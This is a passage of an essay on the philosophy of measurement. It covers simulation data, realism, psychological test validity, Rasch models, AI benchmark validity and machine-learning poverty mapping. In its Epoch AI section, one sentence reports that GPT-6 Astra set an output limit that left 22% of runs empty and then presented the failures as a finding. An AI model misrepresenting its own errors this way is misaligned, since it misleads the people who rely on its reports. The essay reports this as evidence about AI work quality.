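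*Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data* (Lusk 2016) gives the best reply. Physicists make most measurements by calculating one quantity from earlier measurements of others, so if only direct contact made data empirical, most results in physics would not be empirical either. Lusk therefore holds that a simulation's results can be empirical if it starts from measurements of the system it simulates and people can assess its accuracy and uncertainty. This rules out simulations that use no measurements, as well as many complicated simulations whose uncertainty nobody can justifiably estimate.

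Lusk claims only that the data can be empirical, so he can agree with Boge that the computer is not a measuring instrument. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "measurement", but the village example shows that part of it is substantive. If the object is the atmosphere as a whole, its state affects the barometers and thermometers, because they touch it. If the object is the air in the village, that air may have affected none of the instruments, and the estimate relies on a correlation between it and air elsewhere. Scientists therefore have a reason to trust the estimate less than a thermometer reading, even if both have the same stated uncertainty.

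### Does measurement report facts about the world?

Theory and instruments have corrected each other throughout the history of thermometry, in what Chang calls epistemic iteration. Some philosophers infer that measurement doesn't report *interest-independent* facts, which hold whatever people want or choose. According to this view, a form of *coherentism*, a measurement succeeds by fitting with other measurements, theories and practices. Isaac quotes Chang as writing in 2007 that truth, as correspondence to reality, "is beyond our reach". Van Fraassen's reason is that checking a measured temperature against the real one would require access to nature independent of both theory and measurement. (Teller's objection to true values is different, since it concerns the vagueness of words.)

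Isaac's first argument for realism is that methods with different assumptions converge on the same value. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance (such as 12 grams of carbon), in several ways. Jean Perrin calculated it from *Brownian motion*, the jittering of tiny grains suspended in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. Physicists already knew that a mole of electrons carries about 96,500 coulombs. Dividing that by the charge of one electron, about 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives about 6×10²³. The jittering that Perrin used as evidence was a source of noise in Millikan's experiment. Both physicists assumed that matter consists of particles, but neither assumed a value for the number in a mole.

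Isaac's second argument is that repeated measurements can converge on a more precise value only if something in the world is stable enough. People can often rescue a classification by redrawing its boundaries, as with Pluto and the planets, but they can't do this with numbers, because the distances between numbers are settled before anyone measures anything. Early measurements gave Avogadro's constant to two or three significant figures, and by 2014 physicists knew it to at least nine. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, and the pattern of distances between them. He expects these to survive even if physicists completely change their theory of what temperature is.

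His own example shows why this needs qualifying. Millikan's 1913 value for the electron's charge was about 0.6% too low, roughly three times his stated margin of error, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists discovered the mistake when measurements with X-rays and crystals gave a different value. Isaac calls the evidence for fixed points "incontrovertible", which is plausible for the claim that electrons have a stable charge, but not for any particular value of that charge.

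The pattern of distances also depends more on people than Isaac suggests. On the Kelvin scale, oxygen freezes 54 degrees above absolute zero, and water boils another 319 degrees higher. On Thomson's 1848 scale, absolute zero is infinitely far below both points. Thomson chose between the scales partly for convenience, so these distances depend on his choice as well as on the properties of oxygen and water.

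Measurement results may correspond to reality, and we may have good evidence that they do, even though coherentists are right that nobody can step outside all theories and instruments to check. Stas expected atomic weights to be whole numbers, but he got 35.5 for chlorine. A coherentist can say that 35.5 fit better with later measurements, but then has to explain why those measurements also came out near 35.5. The simplest explanation is that chlorine's atomic weight doesn't depend on what chemists expect it to be.

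## How is a test validated when there is no standard to compare it with?

Chemists who doubted a figure for chlorine could weigh its compounds and check the balance with standard masses, but psychologists have no such standard for how well a child reads or how depressed a patient is.

A gauge block works as a standard for length because length has a defined unit and steel barely changes. Depression has no defined unit, and a patient can't serve as the reference object because the illness changes from week to week. Certifying a patient's level of depression would require another test, whose accuracy is just as uncertain. Expert diagnosis is a poor substitute. In 2013 Darrel Regier and colleagues published field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their agreement on major depression was 0.28, on a scale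 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Regnault had no standard for his air thermometers, but at least they agreed to within a fraction of a degree.

### Predictions in place of a standard

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by comparing its scores with a criterion they accepted as correct, such as later school grades. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked what to do when no criterion is good enough. They called an attribute like reading ability a *construct*, and proposed writing down a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations. Researchers derive predictions about test scores from the network and check them. *Construct validity* is the degree to which such evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of the construct.

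One of their examples is a questionnaire about attitudes toward the church. Church members should give more favorable answers than people who never attend. Some people attend out of habit, so attendance isn't the same as a favorable attitude, but if both groups scored the same, there would be serious reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures the attitude.

A reading test supports many such predictions. Scores should rise over a school year, stay about the same when a different teacher gives the test, and help predict which children can follow the written rules of an unfamiliar game. If the last prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure reading ability, the theory is wrong, or the study was flawed. The study would be flawed if, for example, the game mostly required patience. This is Duhem's problem again, and it is harder here because psychologists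 have few laws as secure as the ones physicists used to check OPERA's optical fiber.

Vague predictions make the problem worse because many psychological variables are slightly correlated with one another, so a prediction that two scores will be "positively related" is easily confirmed. Cronbach later complained that researchers had settled for a weak version of the program, in which they welcomed almost any correlation as support.

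### Several traits, each measured by several methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made the checks more specific in 1959. They recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that psychologists measure depression and anxiety in the same patients by questionnaire and by interview:

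| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, interview | Anxiety, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
| Depression, interview | **0.60** | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.28 | **0.55** | 0.45 | (0.82) |

The bold figures are *convergent* evidence, because different methods give similar results for the same trait. The other correlations are lower, which is *discriminant* evidence. The depression questionnaire correlates more strongly with the depression interview (0.60) than with the anxiety interview (0.28) or the anxiety questionnaire (0.50), even though the two questionnaires share a method.

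But sharing a method clearly raises the correlation. Depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.50 when both come from questionnaires but at about 0.3 when the methods differ, perhaps because some people tick high numbers on any form. If the two questionnaires had correlated at 0.75, they would have agreed more closely with each other than with the interviews about the same traits. The psychologists would then have had to suspect that both questionnaires mainly measured a readiness to report distress.

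The figures in parentheses are *reliabilities*, which estimate how well a measure would correlate with a repetition of itself. They concern random error only. The bathroom scale that read 1.6 kilograms low would have a high reliability. Random error also weakens the other correlations, and dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities corrects for this. For depression the result is

0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.69

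Even without random error, the questionnaire and the interview would rank patients somewhat differently, so at least one of them must be affected by something besides depression.

As with the speed of light in 1941, agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods differ in ways that make them less likely to share an error. A questionnaire and an interview both rely on what patients are willing to admit. Adding a relative's report or a recording of the patient's sleep would make a shared error less likely.

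### Does the attribute have to cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argued that validity should not be defined by correlation. Among primary-school children, foot length correlates well with reading ability because both increase with age, but it isn't a valid measure of reading ability because learning to read doesn't affect foot length. Boge objected to calling a simulation a measuring instrument for a similar reason, since the system being simulated has no effect on the computer.

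Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Hunger lowers children's scores on a reading test, but that doesn't make the test a measure of hunger. A defender would have to add that the attribute must cause most of the variation in scores, or cause it in the right way, and then explain what the right way is.

Depression may not meet the requirement that the attribute exist. Borsboom later helped develop a theory in which insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue causes poor concentration, and so on, with no single underlying condition behind the symptoms. If this theory is right, a questionnaire's total score summarizes symptoms and is not caused by a separate condition called "depression".

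Michael Kane's rival account applies validity to a particular interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. A reading score may justify the claim that a child reads better than most classmates without justifying a forecast of how the child will do at university. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) treat the two views as complementary, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how people can establish it. That seems right, and Kane's account resembles Tal's view that accuracy is a property of inferences, not instruments. But someone who checks only interpretations can put off asking whether there is anything to measure.

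### The Rasch model

A count of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that separates the two. Each person has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

*P* = exp(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + exp(*θ* − *b*))

Here exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*. A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. If the ability is one unit higher, then *θ* − *b* = 1 and

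*P* = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73

The same child has a probability of only 0.27 on a question two units harder.

The question's difficulty cancels out when we compare two people's odds of answering correctly. Those odds, *P* / (1 − *P*), equal exp(*θ* − *b*), where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If Ana's ability is 1 and Ben's is 0, Ana's odds are about 2.7 times Ben's on every question. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on which questions the examiner picks, just as a comparison of two rods shouldn't depend on the ruler.

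Psychometricians, who build and analyze such tests, estimate an ability by finding the *θ* at which the probabilities add up to the number of correct answers. Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a child answers two of them correctly. At *θ* = 0.8 the probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 0.8. An estimate from three questions is very uncertain, and real tests use many more.

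A good fit means that one number per child and one per question account for the pattern of answers, apart from chance. If farm children found a passage about tractors much easier than other children of equal ability did, the model would fit the answers on it badly, and the test's makers could remove the passage.

But good fit doesn't reveal what the number measures. If every question demanded the same mixture of vocabulary and patience, the answers could fit perfectly and *θ* would describe the mixture. Nor does fit settle the spacing of the scale. Write *T* for exp(*θ*) and *B* for exp(*b*), and the model becomes

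*P* = *T* / (*T* + *B*)

This version fits any set of answers exactly as well as the first, but a child who was one unit ahead of another on the old scale now has 2.7 times as much ability. Thomson had the same kind of choice between his two temperature scales, but he could at least appeal to thermodynamics and to the air thermometer.

Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Rasch models*, describe a Rasch analysis without a theory of the construct as a black box. They want a theory that predicts a question's difficulty before anyone has answered it. One example is the Knox cube test, in which people repeat from memory a sequence of taps on a row of blocks. The existing items left a gap one unit wide on the difficulty scale. A researcher used an equation for difficulty to design an item that would fall in the gap, and data collected later showed that it did. This is better evidence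 than a model's good fit to existing data, because the prediction was made before the answers existed and could easily have failed.

### Is reading ability a quantity at all?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists assigned numbers to attributes without first investigating whether those attributes have a quantitative structure. This is an empirical question, but Stevens's definition of measurement let them skip it. Michell suspects that many psychological attributes are *heterogeneous orders*, in which people can have more or less of something but the steps between levels differ in kind. For example, the step from recognizing letters to reading a street sign may be a different sort of change from the step from a newspaper to a philosophy book. Stenner and colleagues quote Michell as writing that, if this is so, psychometrics is "destined to join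 astrology, alchemy and phrenology in the dustbin of science".

Psychometricians often answer that the Rasch model is the missing test. Ability and difficulty jointly affect the chance of success, the kind of case that Luce and Tukey's theorem covers. If the probabilities really follow the Rasch formula, their order meets the theorem's conditions. Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* defends a division of labor along these lines. Representational theorists prove statements of the form "if the attribute satisfies these conditions, then this kind of scale represents it", and psychometricians gather evidence about whether the attribute satisfies the conditions. The two groups have mostly ignored each other. Patrick Suppes dismissed psychometrics as an "array of bewildering and conflicting catechisms", and many psychometricians found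 the representational theory's mathematics foreign to their work.

Michell replies with a good argument that the distances on the Rasch scale come entirely from people's inconsistency. If chance played no part in a reading test, a child would answer every question below their ability correctly and every question above it incorrectly. The answers would then show the order of the children and the questions, but not how far apart they are. A more precise test would therefore give less information about the distances. A defender of the scale can reply that inconsistency is a real feature of readers and may depend lawfully on the gap between reader and text, but that needs evidence from outside the formula.

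Stenner and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether Lexile scores capture more than the order of readers and texts. The Lexile scale scores both in the same unit. If a reader improves by 100 Lexiles and then gets a text that is 100 Lexiles harder, the percentage of correct answers should stay the same. This should hold for beginners and experts, and for one person followed over time. Randomly spaced numbers in the same order would fail this test, so success would be evidence that the spacing of the scores is meaningful. Stenner and colleagues call the trade-off an unproven conjecture. Stenner works for MetaMetrics, which makes the Lexile scale, so an independent test would be especially welcome.

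They also answer the point about differences in kind. One more degree can turn ice into water, but temperature is still a quantity. The example shows that qualitative differences don't rule out a quantity, but it doesn't show that reading ability is one.

Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, traces this dispute back to the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner tried to measure the intensity of sensations. The physiologist Johannes von Kries replied that nobody can make sense of one pain being exactly ten times as strong as another. Critics have since confused two complaints. The first is that a procedure, such as a happiness survey, hasn't been shown to measure on an interval scale. The second is that happiness itself has no interval structure. Someone who says that survey answers may rise with the logarithm of happiness makes the first complaint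 but must reject the second, because only a quantity can have a logarithm.

Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell's argument doesn't refute the optimists, because they needn't accept its description of the attribute. An optimist might, for example, regard the ability to read a street sign as a symptom of reading ability rather than a part of it, just as melting is a symptom of temperature. But Larroulet Philippi thinks the optimists then have to say what the underlying attribute is and produce evidence that it is quantitative.

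Suppose one drug lowers severely depressed patients' scores from 24 points to 18, and another lowers milder cases' scores from 12 to 8. The six-point drop shows a larger improvement than the four-point drop only if a point means the same amount of depression at both ends of the scale. Researchers who average such scores to judge antidepressants assume that it does, at least roughly.

### When the concept is the problem

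A test can also correlate well with other measures while it remains unclear what the test should measure. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron accept the logic of construct validation, which balances many sources of evidence, but argue that psychologists apply it to well-being questionnaires while avoiding theory about what well-being is. Suppose someone has adapted to a hard life and reports being quite satisfied. Their high score is right if well-being is satisfaction, but too high if well-being is having good health, friends and real choices. Correlations with income or smiling can't settle which of these the researcher should measure.

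Psychologists who validate a well-being test by its correlations should state what they take well-being to be, because deciding which correlations support the test requires some view of it. They don't need a complete theory, as philosophers have disagreed about well-being since antiquity and researchers can't wait for them to agree.

Nancy Cartwright argues that some concepts, including poverty, are also hard to measure because they combine loosely related features, none of which every case shares. She calls these *Ballung* concepts, from a German word for a cluster. A researcher can replace such a concept with a precise one, which leaves out part of what people meant, or report several indicators side by side, which means there is no longer a single scale.

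Depression illustrates the difficulty. The DSM-5 lists nine symptoms and requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations, and two patients can have the same diagnosis with only one symptom in common. Two people can also get the same questionnaire total, one from sleeplessness, fatigue and poor appetite and the other from guilt and thoughts of death, though a doctor would treat them differently. Because the symptoms tend to occur together, the total still helps predict things such as how much help a person will need, and it may be good enough for that purpose. Using the same total to look for the biological cause of depression is a problem, because patients with high totals may not have the same thing wrong with them.

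### What an AI benchmark score supports

AI researchers now face a version of the psychologists' problem. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. People often read the results as measurements of "reasoning" or "mathematical ability", which have no reference standard either.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's approach to benchmarks. In their version, researchers state what they want to infer from the score, list the conditions under which the inference would hold, look for evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They try this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate in its annual competition fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. The conclusion that computers had become that good at classifying images holds only if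 the result extends from these photographs to new ones of the same kind, then to other collections, and then to image classification in general.

When another group rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, though their ranking stayed the same. The labels are also a problem, because about a fifth of the photographs reasonably fit more than one category. The competition dealt with this by letting a model make five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model got full marks if it guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but none if it guessed two other breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture also showed a street sign.

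Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other data. In Stevens's terms, they treat the score as ordinal outside its own test set. The order is enough to track progress in engineering, but a hospital needs to know how many scans a model will misread.

### Looking for abilities behind the scores

*Large language models*, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text and can attempt almost any written test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies convergent and discriminant evidence to them. If two mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. Otherwise, "mathematical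 ability" might just be a name for doing well on benchmarks.

That worry is realistic. An earlier analysis of 591 language models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor, which they named "artificial general ability", that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect how many parameters the models have, because larger models tend to do better on everything.

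To test this, Kearns used the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The basic statistical model is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is a list of one model's scores, *f* is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, *L* says how much each task depends on each ability, and *e* is error. This version gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then let size influence the abilities and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one like Rasch's. The dominant factor disappeared. Two large factors now accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third, with 14%, resembled a smaller factor from the first version.

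Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but the thesis's results don't support that very well. The S-shaped version without size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-shaped curve seems to explain most of the change. The lesson, which is closer to Michell's, is that the number of abilities an analyst finds can depend on an assumption about how scores are spaced.

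Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from their estimated abilities. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative and 3.56 for size alone. But the advantage over the leading alternative was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns interpreted the abilities only after seeing which tasks depended on them, so the interpretations are hypotheses for others to test.

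### Giving human tests to a machine

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against treating a language model's results on human tests as measurements of human traits. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 doesn't mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate questions using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Answers may relate to the trait differently in a machine, if the machine has the trait at all.

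The formal requirement is *measurement invariance*. Among individuals with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers has to be the same in every group:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the trait, *y* for a level of that trait, and *g* for the group. *F* is the probability distribution, and the bar means "given". If the condition doesn't hold between humans and language models, equal scores don't imply equal amounts of the trait.

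The average score on a personality questionnaire can be misleading. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and for some statements, such as "I am quiet" in a test of extraversion, the examiner reverses the scoring so that 5 becomes 1. Suppose a language model answers 4 to everything and half the statements are reversed. Its average is then 3, which is within the range of human averages in one sample, 2.89 to 3.66. A researcher who looked only at averages could report that the model has a humanlike personality, even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

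Some human exams can still be useful for testing machines despite this objection. A language model that answers the questions on a bar exam correctly has answered legal questions correctly. But people also infer that a human who passes can do the many parts of legal work that the exam doesn't cover, and that inference needs new evidence when the candidate is a language model. Sühr and colleagues want tests built for AI systems from the start, which would still need the same validation.

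### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As in a Rasch analysis, the difficulty of each benchmark comes from the pattern of results, not from anyone's judgment. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150, much as the Celsius scale uses two fixed points. A single number can hide differences in what models do well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

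Epoch's staff have also given models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing a chart or planning a study, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the same two models each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The tie is weak evidence that they are equally good at this work, because there were only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If all the tasks count equally, going from complete failure to complete success on one of them moves the average by 9 points. Each piece of work fell short of what a human colleague could have handed in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

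Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then topped the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none of the six met the employee standard.

A model can lead the index and still fail at office work, because the index compares models with one another and no score on it marks the level of a competent employee. It is unclear why models that do so well on benchmarks fall short in an office. Planning and judgment may be different abilities from the ones most benchmarks test. The difference could also come from how the work is graded, since benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can grade, while human graders may notice, or simply prefer, other qualities.

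Average scores can't separate these explanations, but Campbell and Fiske's design could. Epoch could have both its staff and a computer grade many models on two kinds of work, such as programming and data analysis. If the staff's grades for programming agreed better with their grades for data analysis than with the computer's grades for programming, the grading method would be a large part of what the scores measured.

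## Is a machine-learning output a prediction or a measurement?

Benchmark scores describe the models themselves, but people also use models to estimate quantities in the world, such as how poor a district is. It isn't obvious that such an estimate is a measurement. *The Logit Model Measurement Problem* (Fillmore-Patrick, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants to know the floor area of their apartment. They fit a statistical model to data on a great many apartments, predicting area from the number of bathrooms. Their apartment has one bathroom, so the model predicts 621 square feet. It seems wrong to say that this person has measured the apartment, even if its area is exactly 621 square feet.

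The trouble seems to be that the model's output hardly depends on this particular apartment. Pacing out the rooms is also crude, but it is still a measurement, if a bad one, and the number of paces goes up if the owner extends the living room by 100 square feet. The model's output stays at 621 because it is roughly the average for one-bathroom apartments in the data. It would have been higher if the data had come from a city with larger apartments, even though this apartment would have been the same.

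Adding inputs, such as electricity use and the number of windows, would make the model's output depend more on the individual apartment, but there is no obvious point at which the guess would become a measurement.

### From measuring poverty to predicting an index

Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but surveys are expensive, and in some poor countries more than ten years pass between them. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate poverty from phone records and satellite images. They usually call this "predicting poverty", although they want to know how poor people are now. In 2022 the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argued that the word marks a change in the task itself, which he called *predictive reframing*.

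The researchers set out to measure how poor the people in each district are. Their labels are values of a poverty index calculated from a survey. During testing, they hold back a district's label, and "prediction" is a reasonable word for what the model does. They then apply the model to districts that nobody has surveyed, where its output is, strictly speaking, a prediction of the index value that a survey would have given. They judge the model by how closely its output matches the index, which they take as given, so their evaluation no longer covers whether the index is a good measure of poverty.

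Mussgnug's main case comes from Rwanda. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used records of billions of interactions on the country's largest phone network. They surveyed 856 subscribers by phone, trained a model to reproduce a wealth index based on the answers from the phone records, and applied it to about 1.5 million subscribers. The index came from eight questions about household size, the number of children, and whether the household had electricity, a refrigerator, a radio, a television, a bicycle and a motor scooter.

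The index is the *first principal component* of the answers, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation among respondents as possible. If people with refrigerators also tend to have televisions and electricity, those items get large weights. The calculation uses no information about who is poor, so someone has to argue separately that the strongest shared pattern in the answers is wealth. The pattern could partly reflect access to the power grid, in which case a farmer with good land and many cattle but no electricity might get a low score.

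Mussgnug complains that the paper doesn't validate the index and gives its composition only in the supplementary materials. That is a little harsh, since the team compared its results with a government survey. A district's average predicted wealth had a correlation of about 0.92 with the survey's figure, while the correlation between individual subscribers' predicted wealth and their own answers was about 0.68. But the government's wealth index is also based mostly on questions about possessions and housing, so the comparison shows that the method can reproduce another index of the same kind.

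The developers still presented the work as an answer to the measurement problem. The eScience Institute's *Predicting Poverty And Wealth From Mobile Phone Metadata* quotes Blumenstock saying that "rigorous measurements are key" to decisions about welfare and humanitarian aid.

### Why a good prediction of a good index may not be enough

A defender of the usual practice can propose that developers check that the model reproduces the index, and economists check that the index tracks poverty. Mussgnug replies that both checks can succeed even if the model's output is a poor guide to poverty.

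Suppose the output has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, and the index has a correlation of 0.8 with poverty. If *a* and *b* are the two correlations, *When is correlation transitive* gives the lowest possible correlation between output and poverty:

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28

Cook (2019) explains this with angles in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*. If each variable is represented by an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. If the output and poverty are each 37 degrees from the index but on opposite sides, they are 74 degrees apart, and their correlation is about 0.28. Their arrows could also coincide, in which case the output would correlate perfectly with poverty.

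What decides between these cases is how the model's mismatches with the index, called *residuals*, relate to the index's own mistakes. In this example,

correlation of output with poverty = 0.64 + 0.36*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the part of the output that the index doesn't account for and the part of poverty that the index misses.

Suppose a harvest fails, and many households lose income but keep their radios and bicycles. The index doesn't change, so it now understates their poverty. If these households save money by making fewer calls, the model's output may fall. That would make it a better measurement of poverty, but developers would count the fall as an error because it moves the output away from the index. Cases like this make *ρ* positive. If the households instead call relatives more often to ask for help, and frequent callers in the training data were wealthy, the output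 will rise, which makes *ρ* negative. A test against the index can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the size of the mismatch.

Mussgnug concludes more broadly that developers who aim to reproduce an index can make the estimates cheaper and extend them to more places, but that any improvement on the index itself will count as an error in the model.

The figure of 0.28 is the worst case and requires *ρ* to be exactly −1. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the correlation is 0.64, and *When is correlation transitive* reports that correlations carry over on average. The example shows that two separate checks can't guarantee that a poverty map is good, though it doesn't show that existing maps are bad. For individual Rwandans, the first correlation is 0.68 instead of 0.8, which lowers the minimum possible correlation with poverty to about 0.10.

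### Training as calibration

Mussgnug proposes thinking of such models as *automatically calibrated model-based measurements*. Choosing a type of model is like choosing the form of a calibration equation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit reference values, much as a technician fits a line to a caliper's readings on blocks of known length. The test set corresponds to an extra block that the technician didn't use for the fit. Applying the model to a new district is like measuring a part of unknown length.

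People say that a watch set by an atomic clock tells the time, not that it predicts what the atomic clock would show. Similarly, Mussgnug holds that a survey index is only a reference for calibration, and that the finished model is supposed to measure poverty. Developers who accepted this would have to defend their choice of index, compare it with others, and find out how the residuals relate to poverty.

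In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) points out that metrologists judge a clock against the definition of the second, taking into account the known biases and uncertainties of the standard they calibrated it against. If they judged the clock by how closely it reproduced the standard's frequency, it would inherit the standard's errors. Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model only by its agreement with the labels.

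The "model-based" part of Mussgnug's proposal comes from Marcel Boumans, a philosopher and historian of economics. Boumans (2004), in *Measuring Instruments in Economics*, argues that economists' measuring instruments are models, because nobody can put an economy in a laboratory and attach a device to it. Let *y* be something economists can observe, *x* the quantity they want, and *z* any other influence on *y*. If *y* = *F*(*x*, *z*), then for small changes

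Δ*y* = (∂*F*/∂*x*)Δ*x* + (∂*F*/∂*z*)Δ*z*

The last term is the disturbance. In a laboratory, experimenters can make it small by holding *z* constant. Economists usually can't, so they look for relationships in which *y* is insensitive to *z* (∂*F*/∂*z* is close to zero). But from observation alone, they can't tell whether *z* had little effect because *y* is insensitive to it or because *z* happened not to change.

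A change in the price of phone calls could cause this problem in poverty mapping. Suppose the price was constant over the period the training data cover, and people made 4 calls a week for each point of wealth. A simple model would divide the number of calls by 4. Then a competitor enters the market, prices fall, and people make 6 calls a week for each point. A household whose wealth stays at 5 points goes from 20 calls to 30, and the model's output rises from 5 to 7.5. The map would show the whole country as 50% richer. The developers could not have detected this error with their test set, because it came from the same period as the training data.

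Boumans adds that the social sciences have no constants like those of physics, and that the facts available for calibration are more local and don't last as long. This weakens the comparison with a watch, because phone use may not be related to wealth in the same way everywhere, while caesium atoms have the same frequency in every country. Blumenstock (2018) reports that a simplified version of the Rwandan method also worked for 1,234 people in Afghanistan, which has a very different economy. This is good evidence that researchers can survey people in a new country and train a model on their answers, but it doesn't show that they could use the Rwandan model there without a new survey. Countries with no recent survey need the maps most.

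### Predictions shrink toward the average

Training also differs from ordinary calibration in its direction. The technician models the caliper's reading as a function of length, then solves the equation for length. Supervised learning usually fits the wanted value directly as a function of the input, as in the apartment example. The two methods give nearly the same result for a good caliper, whose readings scatter very little, but quite different results for phone records.

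Suppose outputs and survey scores correlate at 0.68, as they do for individuals in Rwanda, the relationship is linear, and training minimizes the average squared error. Among people whose survey score is 2 standard deviations below average, the average output is only 0.68² × 2 ≈ 0.92 standard deviations below. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score at least 2 standard deviations below average, but only about 0.2% of the outputs are that low, so an agency that counted the very poor from the outputs would miss most of them.

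Dividing every output by 0.68² removes this systematic error, so the outputs are right on average at each level of wealth. But it also magnifies the scatter, raising the typical error from 0.73 standard deviations to 1.08, so the corrected outputs are worse predictions of the survey score. The best prediction for a person uses information from everyone else in the training data, but a metrologist would normally want a result that depends only on that person.

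This separates prediction from measurement only partly, because scientists who estimate past weather also combine observations with a forecast, which pulls the estimate away from the thermometer reading. It also matters only for some purposes. Dividing all the outputs by the same number doesn't change how people rank, so an agency that simply helps the poorest tenth would choose the same people.

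### A model of the data

Tal compares measurement and machine-learning prediction and finds that they involve similar inferences. The table illustrates the comparison with a caliper and a model for phone records.

| | Measuring a part with a caliper | Predicting wealth from phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable data to start from | readings on blocks of known length | records of people who answered a survey |
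| Modeling phase | fit a calibration equation | train the model |
| Application | a new part | a new subscriber |
| Input | a physical object | a representation, such as a list of calls |
| How the process works | mostly material | computational |
| What the model describes | how the caliper responds to length, temperature and so on | patterns in the data |

The last row shows the most important difference. Tal says that a machine-learning model is a model of the data and not of the measurement process. A technician includes the thermal expansion of steel in the equation for a caliper because physics gives a reason to expect an effect. According to UW Information School's *iSchool research estimates poverty and wealth cell phone metadata* (2016), the Rwandan team instead used an algorithm to sort through thousands of patterns for those most correlated with wealth, and tried not to bring expectations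 about which ones would be useful.

The same article describes a pattern that does have an explanation. In a practice known as "flashing", a poorer person calls a wealthier friend and quickly hangs up so that the friend will call back. Someone who knows this, and not just the correlation, can anticipate when the pattern will stop indicating wealth, for instance when calls become free and nobody needs to flash.

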